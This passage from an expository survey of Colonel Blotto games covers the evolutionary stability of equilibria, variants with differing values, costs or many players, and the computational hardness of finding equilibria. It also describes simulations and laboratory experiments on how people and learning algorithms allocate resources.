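and the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) never changes. The populations therefore circle around the equilibrium, where both shares are 1/2. If 80% of Blotto's population starts with (2,1) and the enemy's is evenly split, (0,2) spreads among the enemy until it reaches 80%. Then (1,2) spreads on Blotto's side, then (2,0) on the enemy's, then (2,1) again. A small loop takes about 12.6 units of time. Over a full lap, Blotto's side earns 1/2 on average, which is the value of the game.

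The other allocations don't stop the cycle. The enemy's (1,1) appears in no optimal strategy and dies out. After that, (3,0) earns the same as (2,1), and (0,3) earns the same as (1,2).

Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that when players have separate roles, only a strict equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable. An equilibrium is strict if each side's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. A strict equilibrium must be pure, because a mixed strategy is never the only best reply. In a single population, a mixed strategy can survive because newcomers who match its payoff do badly against each other. But newcomers in Blotto's population never play each other, so selection doesn't remove them if they earn as much as everyone else against the enemy.

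If the battlefields are equally valuable and both sides have soldiers to move, classic Blotto has no strict equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, a strict equilibrium has to be the only equilibrium, since optimal strategies are interchangeable. Renumbering the battlefields turns any equilibrium into another one, so the only candidate is for both players to divide their soldiers evenly. If the budgets are equal, either player can move a soldier from one battlefield to another and still break even. If one budget is larger, the other player loses every battlefield and does no worse by moving a soldier. So Roberson's mixed solution for unequal budgets describes optimal play, but selection doesn't keep two populations at that solution.

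Differences in value don't usually help either side as long as the players agree on them. Schwartz and colleagues solve the game for unequal budgets when there are enough battlefields of each value (at least three). With budgets of 12 and 15, three battlefields worth 1 and three worth 2, the weaker side expects 40% of the total value, the same as if all six were worth the same amount. The equilibria are again mixed.

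### When the players disagree about values

If the players value the battlefields differently, one side's gain no longer has to be the other's loss. Suppose A and B have one indivisible soldier each. A values the two battlefields at 3 and 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. They split the value of a tied battlefield, including one that both leave empty. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B at the first | B at the second |
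|---|---|---|
| A at the first | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| A at the second | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

When each takes their favourite, both earn 3, and either would drop to 2 by moving. This equilibrium is strict, so it is stable. Populations that start far from it also reach it, because a player earns 1 more at their favourite whatever the other does. If 1% of each population starts at its favourite, 99% will be there after about 9.2 units of time.

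Disagreement isn't the only reason for stability in such a tiny game. If both players valued the battlefields at 3 and 1, both populations would settle on fighting over the first, for a payoff of 2 each. A better test is a game that cycles when the players agree, such as three soldiers against two. Here are its payoffs if Blotto values the battlefields at 3 and 1 and the enemy values them at 1 and 3:

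| Blotto / enemy | (2,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 3.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| (2,1) | 2.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |
| (1,2) | 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| (0,3) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Now (1,2) against (0,2) is a strict equilibrium. Blotto wins the first battlefield with one soldier and ties the second. The enemy could win the first instead, but values it too little to give up the tie on the second. Populations that start with every allocation present reach this equilibrium. If both sides valued the battlefields at 3 and 1, there would be no pure equilibrium.

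For a pure equilibrium to exist, a slight preference for the first battlefield is enough for Blotto, but the enemy must value the second more than twice as much as the first. If the enemy's preference were weaker, the enemy would answer (1,2) by attacking the first battlefield, and the game would again have no pure equilibrium.

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games*, work out in general which values support a pure equilibrium, and give an algorithm that finds the allocations when one exists. Their earlier paper, *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2009), suggests using such games to settle several issues between two parties with opposed preferences. Each party gets a number of votes to spread over the issues and can then win the ones it cares about most, as A and B do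 when they earn 3 each instead of 2.

These results concern existence and computation, and a pure equilibrium need not be strict. For example, suppose A and B have two soldiers each instead of one. If A plays (2,0) and B plays (0,2), both win their favourite battlefields, but A could play (1,1) and still earn 3. Selection won't remove (1,1) from A's population while everyone in B's plays (0,2). Both sides keep winning their favourites, so the outcome is stable, but the allocations can drift.

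### When soldiers cost something to use

Charging for soldiers also means that the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Kaźmierowski (2025), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, lets players keep soldiers back and charges them both for the total they use and for what they send to each battlefield. Adding each player's costs to the opponent's payoff makes this game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives, because a player can't affect what the opponent spends. The zero-sum game therefore has the same equilibria as the original. It also has the same paths under the replicator equation, because the differences between the payoffs of a player's strategies don't change.

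The adjusted game is equivalent to an ordinary Blotto game with one extra battlefield, which holds the unused soldiers. Algorithms for ordinary Blotto can therefore solve it in polynomial time.

In one of Kaźmierowski's examples, there are two battlefields, each player has up to two soldiers, and each soldier used costs 1. The payoff is battlefields won minus battlefields lost, minus the cost. Against an opponent who plays (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1), each of these four allocations earns the same payoff, so any mixture of them is an equilibrium strategy. A population in which everyone plays (0,0) earns 0 per game and one in which everyone plays (1,1) loses 2 per game, but selection doesn't favour (0,0) over (1,1), because a player's payoff among these four allocations depends only on what the opponent does.

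If a soldier costs more than 1, (0,0) is the only best reply to itself, so a population that sends no soldiers is stable. If a soldier costs less than 1, players use all their soldiers, as in the classic game.

### Three or more players on each battlefield

In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020) study k players with equal, divisible budgets who compete on the same n battlefields. The player with the largest force on a battlefield wins its value, and players who tie for the largest force share it.

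Suppose the battlefields have equal value and each player has a budget of X. If F(x) is the probability that a rival sends less than x, a player who sends x beats all k − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ᵏ⁻¹. As in the two-player game, this has to rise in a straight line, or some amounts would do better than others. That gives

F(x) = (x/h)^(1/(k − 1)), where h = kX/n.

Roger Myerson found these marginals in 1993 for a multiplayer General Lotto game. They are uniform with two players, but with more players, small amounts become more common and the upper limit rises. With three players, six soldiers each and three battlefields, a player sends at most x soldiers to a given battlefield with probability √(x/6). Half of the amounts are below 1.5, but a player sometimes sends almost everything to one battlefield.

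The amounts still have to add up to the budget. For three players and three battlefields, this can be done with a sphere:

1. Pick a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1.
2. Square its three coordinates, which then add up to 1.
3. Multiply each by the budget.

Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, by the same fact from Archimedes that the dome construction uses, so its square has the right distribution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend this to any number of battlefields for three players, if no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. For other numbers of players, their method requires that the battlefields can be divided into k groups of equal value.

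They also cite a general theorem to show that an equilibrium always exists. Bichler and Ghosh note in their November 2026 paper that such theorems' conditions can fail in continuous Blotto, even with two players. The explicit constructions don't depend on the theorem.

We can also use the marginals to check stability. Suppose the three players in each game come from one population that plays the equilibrium strategy, and a few newcomers always play (2,2,2). A newcomer facing two equilibrium players wins each battlefield with probability 1/3, or one battlefield on average, the same as everyone else. But if one of the rivals is another newcomer, the two tie on every battlefield and share it whenever the third player sends less than 2. That happens 58% of the time, so each newcomer wins only 0.87 battlefields on average. An equilibrium player facing one newcomer and one equilibrium player still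 averages 1. The newcomers therefore do worse than equilibrium players once they are common enough to meet each other.

This works for every newcomer with different marginals. Let G be the population's marginal distribution on a battlefield. An equilibrium player beats two random members there with probability equal to the average of G(x)², with x drawn from F. Since (G − F)² can't be negative,

G² ≥ 2GF − F².

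The average of F² is 1/3, and the budget ensures that the average of 2GF over all the battlefields is at least 2/3. So an equilibrium player always wins at least 1/3 of the battlefields, and more than that if the population's marginals differ from F. With two players, the corresponding expression has no square, and the advantage disappears. A third player thus has much the same effect as a penalty for ties. (This isn't a full proof of convergence, because divisible soldiers allow infinitely many allocations.)

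The evolutionary stability of a mixed equilibrium depends on all the players coming from one population. Boix-Adserà and colleagues mention ecology as an application, with several species competing for niches and evolving their allocations by natural selection. If each species always has the same role, its members never play against each other, so by Selten's argument a mixed equilibrium isn't evolutionarily stable.

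Several papers extend the existence results:

- Jayanti (2021), in *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces*, replaces separate battlefields with a continuous territory, such as the area where mobile networks compete on signal strength.
- Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplayer General Lotto game*, allow unequal budgets and player-specific values. An equilibrium always exists, but unlike in the two-player version, the marginals may not be unique. When there are many players, each usually contests only a few battlefields.
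- Ewerhart and Kovenock (2021), in *A Class of N-Player Colonel Blotto Games With Multidimensional Private Information*, assume that players don't know each other's values. If there are more battlefields than players, they find an equilibrium in which a player sends more to a battlefield the more they value it.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

An equilibrium may exist but take too long to find. In *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, Bichler and Ghosh (September 2026) study games in which soldiers can't be divided and tied players share a battlefield equally. They prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. That problem always has a solution, but no fast algorithm for it is known.

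The problem is hard even if every player has only three soldiers. Each player then has few enough allocations to list, so the difficulty comes from how the players interact. If each has one soldier, a pure equilibrium always exists and is easy to compute, but the case of two soldiers is open.

That proof needs many players, and the error it permits shrinks as their number grows. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, October 2026) showed that five players are enough if the answer must be sufficiently accurate. The tie rule is crucial. If every player who ties for the largest force gets the full value of the battlefield, a pure equilibrium exists and a computer can find it in polynomial time, whatever the budgets.

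Even games with two players can be hard to solve if the payoffs are more complicated. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove this for games with two battlefields, where a player's payoff rises in a few steps with the number of soldiers sent and one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

These computational results also limit what learning can do. If some simple rule always brought players close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, a computer could simulate the rule and solve the problem quickly. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no such rule works for all of these games, although a simple rule may still work well in many of them.

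### A population with rich and poor players

Another way to model many players is to match them in pairs. In the Population Lotto Game of Artiglio and colleagues, players in a very large population have different budgets. Each chooses a probability distribution over amounts, with an average equal to their budget. Players are then paired at random, each draws an amount from their distribution, and the larger amount wins. The game was inspired by sport, where results tend to follow a ranking even though rock-paper-scissors patterns seem possible.

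In equilibrium, players sort into leagues, and anyone in a higher league always beats anyone in a lower one. Suppose half the players have a budget of 1 and half have a budget of 4. The poorer players can draw amounts uniformly between 0 and 2, and the richer ones between 2 and 6. A poorer player beats another poorer player half the time and never beats a richer one, for a success rate of 25%. To compete with the richer group, poorer players would need amounts above 2, where each extra soldier adds less to the chance of winning than one below 2 does.

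If the budgets are 1 and 2 instead, there is only one league. The population as a whole draws uniformly between 0 and 3, and the poorer group wins 1/3 of its games while the richer group wins 2/3. Two groups of equal size split completely into two leagues once the richer budget is at least three times the poorer one.

Cycles can persist within a league. Artiglio and colleagues give an example with three equally common strategies, each of which beats the next with probability 5/9. Together, the three strategies produce a uniform distribution, so no player can gain by switching.

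They also give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium for any finite list of budgets. This equilibrium is stable in the sense that if everyone above some budget leaves, the remaining players are still in equilibrium, but selection wouldn't necessarily lead a population there. In the first example, a player with a budget of 1 wins 25% of the time with any distribution between 0 and 2 that has the right average, so selection doesn't favour one of these distributions over another while the population is in equilibrium.

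### A round-robin tournament

Nathaniel and Hassin (2026), in *A Resource Allocation Tournament*, study a league season in which each of n players faces every other player once. Before the season, each player divides one unit of a resource among their n − 1 matches, without knowing which opponent they will face in each match. The player who put more into a match gets a point, and a draw gives each half a point.

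If players maximize their points, the game with several rivals is essentially two-player Blotto with n − 1 battlefields. With four or more players, any strategy with the uniform marginals of the two-player game is an equilibrium, but no fixed allocation is. Better replies to fixed allocations can cycle, as with (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1).

The three-player game becomes stable if only the tournament winner gets a prize, which players share if they tie for first. Suppose two players divide their resource evenly between their two matches, (1/2, 1/2). If the third player does the same, all three tie and each gets 1/3 of the prize. If the third player deviates, they win one match and lose the other, for one point. The opponent who beat them also draws the other match and finishes with a point and a half, so the deviator gets nothing. The even split is therefore a strict equilibrium.

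The even split can also take over a population that plays something else. Nathaniel and Hassin show that an even splitter gets at least 1/3 on average against any two rivals, and more if either of them plays unevenly. The even split therefore always spreads under the replicator equation when players are drawn from a single population. If 1% of the population starts with it and the rest play (0.6, 0.4), it reaches 99% after about 57 units of time.

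With four players and a single prize, there is no pure symmetric equilibrium, and nobody has a formula for a mixed one. Nathaniel and Hassin approximate it on a grid of 884 allocations, using best-response dynamics with inertia. They start by giving every allocation equal probability. In round t, they find every allocation whose estimated chance of winning is within 0.01 of the best, and move a fraction 1/t of the probability to those allocations. The shrinking steps resemble fictitious play, but Nathaniel and Hassin estimate payoffs from simulated tournaments because there are too many combinations of three opponents to calculate them exactly.

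At an exact equilibrium, no reply wins more than 25% of the time. The table shows how far some other strategies are from that:

| Strategy of the other three players | Best reply's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Every division equally likely | 36.2% |
| A two-player optimum with uniform marginals | 30.2% |
| Three independent uniform draws, scaled to fit the budget | 29.9% |
| Best result from 1,000 rounds of the algorithm | about 25.4% |

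The algorithm finds a strategy in which larger amounts are more common than smaller ones, up to a point where their frequency drops sharply to almost zero. The pattern is similar with five players and a grid of 8,037 allocations. After about 1,250 rounds of the five-player game, the best reply wins less than 21% of the time, compared with 20% at equilibrium. These runs show the method can get close to an equilibrium, but there is no proof that it always does, or that a population under selection would stay there.

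## What do simulated populations and human players end up doing?

Simulated populations and human players both reproduce some broad features of optimal play, such as the weaker side concentrating its soldiers. They rarely reproduce the exact optimal mix of strategies, and there is little evidence that people get closer to it by learning.

### A genetic algorithm

Vié (2021), in *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, evolves allocations on a computer. Each of the two players has a population of 50 allocations, which are random at the start. Every generation goes through three steps:

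1. Selection: each allocation plays every allocation in the rival population. It scores 1 when it wins more total value than its rival and 1/2 for a draw. The algorithm then draws three allocations, with probability proportional to their scores, and keeps the best two as parents.
2. Recombination: the parents produce a child, which is a weighted average of the two with a random weight.
3. Mutation: with a probability of 2% per battlefield (20% in a game with ten), a new random allocation replaces the child. Smaller mutations move up to one soldier between two battlefields.

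The algorithm produces 48 children this way. The two remaining places go to the best allocation from the old generation and a mutated copy of it.

Recombination is the main difference from the replicator equation, where members copy whole allocations. An equal blend of (4,2,0) and (0,2,4) is (2,2,2), which is a different type from both. Blending therefore pulls a population towards its average, even if the equilibrium requires members to play different allocations from each other.

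Vié first tested the algorithm on three battlefields worth 0, 1/3 and 2/3, with equal budgets. In equilibrium, both players send everything to the last battlefield, because a player who sends any less loses it and can win at most 1/3 elsewhere. The best allocations in both populations did this by generation 50. But this equilibrium is pure and strict, so selection alone would keep a population there. The test can't show how the algorithm behaves in a game where strategies cycle.

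The second test had ten battlefields with evenly spaced values and budgets of 10. The benchmark divided the budget in proportion to the square of each battlefield's value, a rule Vié derived for a continuum of battlefields. After 1,000 generations, the evolved allocations followed a similar curve on a graph, though Vié did not calculate a distance between the two. When played against the benchmark, the evolved allocation lost in early generations and later won.

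Vié counts this as a success, but it means that the benchmark isn't an equilibrium of the game tested. With equal budgets and shared values, nothing can beat an optimal strategy on average. The derivation treats the rival's value for a battlefield as a random draw, whereas in the test both players had the same values. Suppose these run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark then sends 2.84 of its 10 soldiers to the most valuable battlefield. An opponent who abandons that battlefield can outnumber the benchmark on all the others and win 80% of the total value. (The benchmark also assumes that players maximise the value they win, while the algorithm's score counts contests won.)

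### What convergence can mean

If the equilibrium is mixed, the population's shares might settle at it, or they might keep changing while only their averages over time settle there, as under the replicator equation. Vié mostly reports the average of the best allocations from all generations so far, which can settle even if the population is still cycling.

Averaging amounts also loses more information than averaging shares. In the six-soldier game, any type played in random order sends an average of two soldiers to each battlefield. A population at the 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 optimum and one that always plays (6,0,0) therefore have the same average allocation, (2,2,2), which itself loses to (3,3,0).

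A better test is how much the best reply can earn against the current population as well as against the pooled record of past play. A contest with one fixed benchmark can't establish either amount.

### Simulations with a weaker side

Vié also gave one side 95%, 90% or 85% of the other's budget and fitted a curve to each side's average allocation. A steeper curve means the side concentrates more on valuable battlefields.

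When both sides valued the battlefields equally, the weaker side concentrated more than the stronger one at 95% and 90%, but less at 85%. Vié argues that at 85% the gap was too large for the weaker side to compete for the most valuable battlefield, so it turned to less valuable ones. When the sides valued the battlefields differently, the weaker side concentrated more and more as its budget fell.

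If both sides maximise value and agree on what the battlefields are worth, the weaker side in these games should leave each battlefield empty with probability 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on its budget. This probability is the same for every battlefield, whatever its value, so both sides' average allocations should be proportional to value. The simulated weaker side instead shifted its average towards particular battlefields. With 95% of the stronger side's budget, it even beat the stronger side during learning, although a stronger side that plays optimally wins more than half of the value on average. The evolved strategies are therefore better evidence of how the two populations adapted to each other than of what optimal play looks like.

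When the two sides had equal budgets but valued the battlefields differently, their average allocations became almost identical in shape, with a correlation above 0.99. Both concentrated on battlefields that were valuable to both. When only one side wanted a battlefield, the other withdrew, so the first could hold it with fewer soldiers. Vié compares this to US presidential campaigns, which spend little in safe states. Most of these results come from a single random seed, although Vié states that they hold for other seeds.

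### Fifty million rounds of fictitious play

In *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the record of past play. Each player divides 120 soldiers among six battlefields, and a tied battlefield counts as a loss for both. The game comes from a tournament with thousands of people that Arad and Rubinstein reported in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*.

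The simulated players chose among the game's 436,140 allocation types instead of its 235 million ordered allocations. After 50 million rounds, the learned strategy used 11,008 of these types.

This tie rule penalizes ties, so if both players use the same equilibrium strategy, its marginals must be uniform, with a probability of 1/41 for each amount from 0 to 40. Learning selects among the many mixtures that fit, and some simple types ranked near the top. The table compares their ranks with the choices people made in the tournament. The third column shows the largest share each type could have with uniform marginals. For example, the even split can't make up more than 1/41 of play, because otherwise the amount 20 would be too common.

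| Allocation type | Rank in learned strategy | Largest possible share in equilibrium | Students who chose it | Newspaper readers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20,20,20,20,20) | 1 | 2.4% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| (24,24,24,24,24,0) | 8 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| (40,40,40,0,0,0) | 12 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| (30,30,30,30,0,0) | 19 | 3.7% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| (21,21,21,21,21,15) | 30 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
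| (120,0,0,0,0,0) | Not used | 0% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Eight of the nine most popular ordered allocations in the tournament belong to types in the simulation's top 30. The exception is (120,0,0,0,0,0). Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that no equilibrium of this game uses an allocation with soldiers on only one or two battlefields. But people chose the even split almost five times as often as any equilibrium with uniform marginals allows, and (30,30,30,30,0,0) at least three times as often.

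### A tournament that everyone played once

Arad and Rubinstein collected allocations from 4,605 students in 129 game theory classes and from 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each person submitted one allocation, which was matched against everyone else's in the same tournament. The only prize was that the top three finishers had their names announced.

In a symmetric equilibrium, a player would win about 2.93 battlefields on average, and every allocation in use would do equally well. The students' scores varied widely. The even split averaged 2.33, (120,0,0,0,0,0) averaged 0.99, and the best allocation, (2,31,31,31,23,2), averaged 3.83. That allocation also won the readers' tournament, where someone else had chosen it independently.

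The winning allocation took advantage of other players' predictable choices. Its 31s beat the popular 30s, and its 2s beat battlefields that other players left empty or gave one soldier. It wins four battlefields against the even split and an average of four against (30,30,30,30,0,0) in random order. Against an equilibrium player, it would win only the usual 2.93 on average.

Arad and Rubinstein argue that people don't compare whole allocations, because there are far too many. They think about a few features separately and reason in steps about each:

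- The number of battlefields to reinforce. The starting point is the even split, which reinforces none. The next step is to reinforce five, as in (24,24,24,24,24,0), which beats the even split on five battlefields. The step after that is to reinforce four, as in (30,30,30,30,0,0). Further steps are less clear, because reinforcing three does worse against people who stopped earlier.
- The last digit. Round numbers are the starting point. Someone who expects a 30 sends 31, and someone who expects 31 sends 32.
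- The order of the battlefields, where there's no obvious sequence of steps.

The data fit this account fairly well. Among the students, 26% reinforced exactly four battlefields, and 62% of all amounts ended in 0. Students who reinforced four took a median of 192 seconds to decide, compared with 113 for those who reinforced none. The readers had also played a simpler game in which each additional step of reasoning leads a player to choose a number one lower. About 55% of the readers who reinforced four or five battlefields in Blotto had made choices that suggested one to three steps in the simpler game, compared with 35% of those who reinforced none.

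In *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, Arad and Penczynski (2024) read the messages that players in teams of two exchanged before making their choices in several allocation games. The vast majority of players discussed features of strategies instead of individual allocations.

This way of thinking doesn't produce the uniform marginals of equilibrium play. The students sent 0 soldiers to a battlefield 14% of the time and 30 soldiers 15% of the time, whereas equilibrium play would send each amount 2.4% of the time. They also favoured the middle of the list, a pattern an opponent can exploit. They left the sixth battlefield empty 22% of the time but the third and fourth only 11%.

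None of this is evidence about learning, because nobody played twice. Fictitious play and step-by-step reasoning can both lead from an even split towards allocations that beat it, so we can't use a similar ranking of allocations to distinguish between them.

### People with unequal budgets

Under the classic rule with unequal budgets, the weaker side should abandon some battlefields at random and the stronger side should cover them all. Modak Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2013), in *An experimental investigation of Colonel Blotto games*, found both patterns in the laboratory. They also tested the lottery rule, where both sides should split their resources evenly, and the main predictions again held. A general preference for leaving battlefields empty would not explain why players behaved differently under the two rules.

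*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, a 2009 working paper, reported support for all the theory's major predictions. The published version reports support for the theory's "main qualitative predictions". This more cautious wording suits the evidence, since leaving some battlefields empty is only one part of the optimal strategy. These patterns describe how people played, but don't by themselves show whether anyone learned to play that way.

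In *Age-related differences in strategic competition*, Horn, Avrahami and colleagues (2021) measured how often the weaker side left battlefields empty. They ran two studies, each with 60 adults aged 19 to 35 and 60 aged 65 or over. Players divided points among four battlefields against changing opponents, playing 25 rounds with 48 points and 25 with 96. The computer picked one battlefield at random each round, and whoever had sent more points there won €0.20. Since every battlefield was equally likely to count, a player's best plan was to maximise the expected number of battlefields won.

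With 48 points against 96, the weaker side should leave half of its battlefields empty and win 25% of the rounds. When people played others of their own age, the younger adults left slightly fewer than half empty and the older adults left substantially fewer. The weaker players still won 27% of rounds among the younger adults and 25% among the older adults, neither significantly different from 25%.

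The win rates are a poor test of how well the weaker side plays. Against a stronger side that plays optimally, the weaker side wins about 25% of the time no matter how it divides its 48 points. A win rate near 25% can also result when both sides make mistakes that cancel out.

In the second study, younger adults played against older adults. The younger adults won 56% of the rounds when each side had 48 points and 52% when each had 96, which wasn't significantly more than half. When the budgets were unequal, younger adults won 78% of rounds as the stronger side and 26% as the weaker side, while older adults won 74% and 22% in the same roles. Some of the older adults' allocations were therefore exploitable, even though their results against each other had matched the theory. Still, the size of the two budgets explained about 30% of the variation in how people allocated their points, while age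 explained about 3%.

*Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) reports a related experiment, a voting game in which members of a majority and a minority each spread a fixed number of votes over several issues. Each side is like an army whose soldiers choose their own battlefields. Here too, the minority's members deviated from equilibrium strategies, but their side won as often as the theory predicts.

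### Average and individual play in the lottery game

The lottery version is easier to test because its equilibrium is a single allocation. Duffy and Matros had 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh each divide 120 tokens among four battlefields. The students played 20 rounds to maximise the total value won and 20 rounds to win a majority of the value, and the order of the two goals varied. They faced randomly chosen opponents from a group of six and saw both allocations after each round.

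| Battlefield values | Objective | Equilibrium allocation | Average allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total value | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total value | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

Every average allocation is within about 6 tokens of the equilibrium. The battlefield worth 10 is the most striking case. Students sent it about 4 tokens with the first set of values, where winning it can never change who gets a majority. That rose to about 19 with the second set, where it's as important as the battlefields worth 20 and 25.

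Individual students were much further from the equilibrium allocation. Using regressions, Duffy and Matros estimate that the typical gap at the start of play was roughly 14 to 20 tokens per battlefield. Such variety could be part of an equilibrium in the classic game, but in the lottery game it is error, because everyone should choose the same allocation.

Play changed little over the rounds. Of the eight battlefields (four in each set of values), only one showed a significant trend in the number of tokens. Students gradually placed fewer on the battlefield worth 10 in the first set when the aim was to win a majority. Group averages tended to move towards the equilibrium between the first five rounds and the last five, but individual students' gaps from it barely shrank. In the case with the clearest improvement, the typical gap fell from about 14 tokens to 13 over 20 rounds.

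Weak incentives may be part of the reason. With the first set of values and total value as the aim, the equilibrium allocation earns 50.2 of the 100 points against the students' average allocation. Copying the average earns 50, and even (60,20,30,10) earns 48.7. Students were paid 20 cents a point, for only one of the 20 rounds under each objective.

### Did players learn or work it out beforehand?

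In Duffy and Matros's data, students sent more to the battlefield worth 10 when it could affect the majority than when it couldn't, and this difference was already present in the first round under the majority objective. They had not yet seen a result under that objective, so they must have worked out at least part of the answer from the instructions, a quiz, or any earlier rounds under the other objective.

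The other experiments are less conclusive. Arad and Rubinstein's newspaper readers reinforced four or five battlefields more often than the students did. The readers may have been more sophisticated, or the two games they played beforehand may have prompted deeper reasoning. Horn and colleagues gave players practice rounds, and their main results pool all the paid rounds, which mixes first impressions with later adjustments. They found no significant effect of which budget people played first, so 25 rounds with one budget didn't noticeably change play with the other.

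To detect learning in the classic game, researchers need to track how the best reply's potential earnings change across rounds. In the Nottingham experiment on majority contests, researchers did this over 45 rounds and found no consistent improvement, although players hedged more.

Imitation is even harder to find in these data, because none of the players could identify the most successful player and copy that person's allocation. The students in Pittsburgh saw only their own opponent's allocation each round, those in Nottingham faced the same opponent throughout, and Horn and colleagues' players saw only the amounts on one battlefield. These experiments therefore can't show whether a human population that learns by imitation would cycle.
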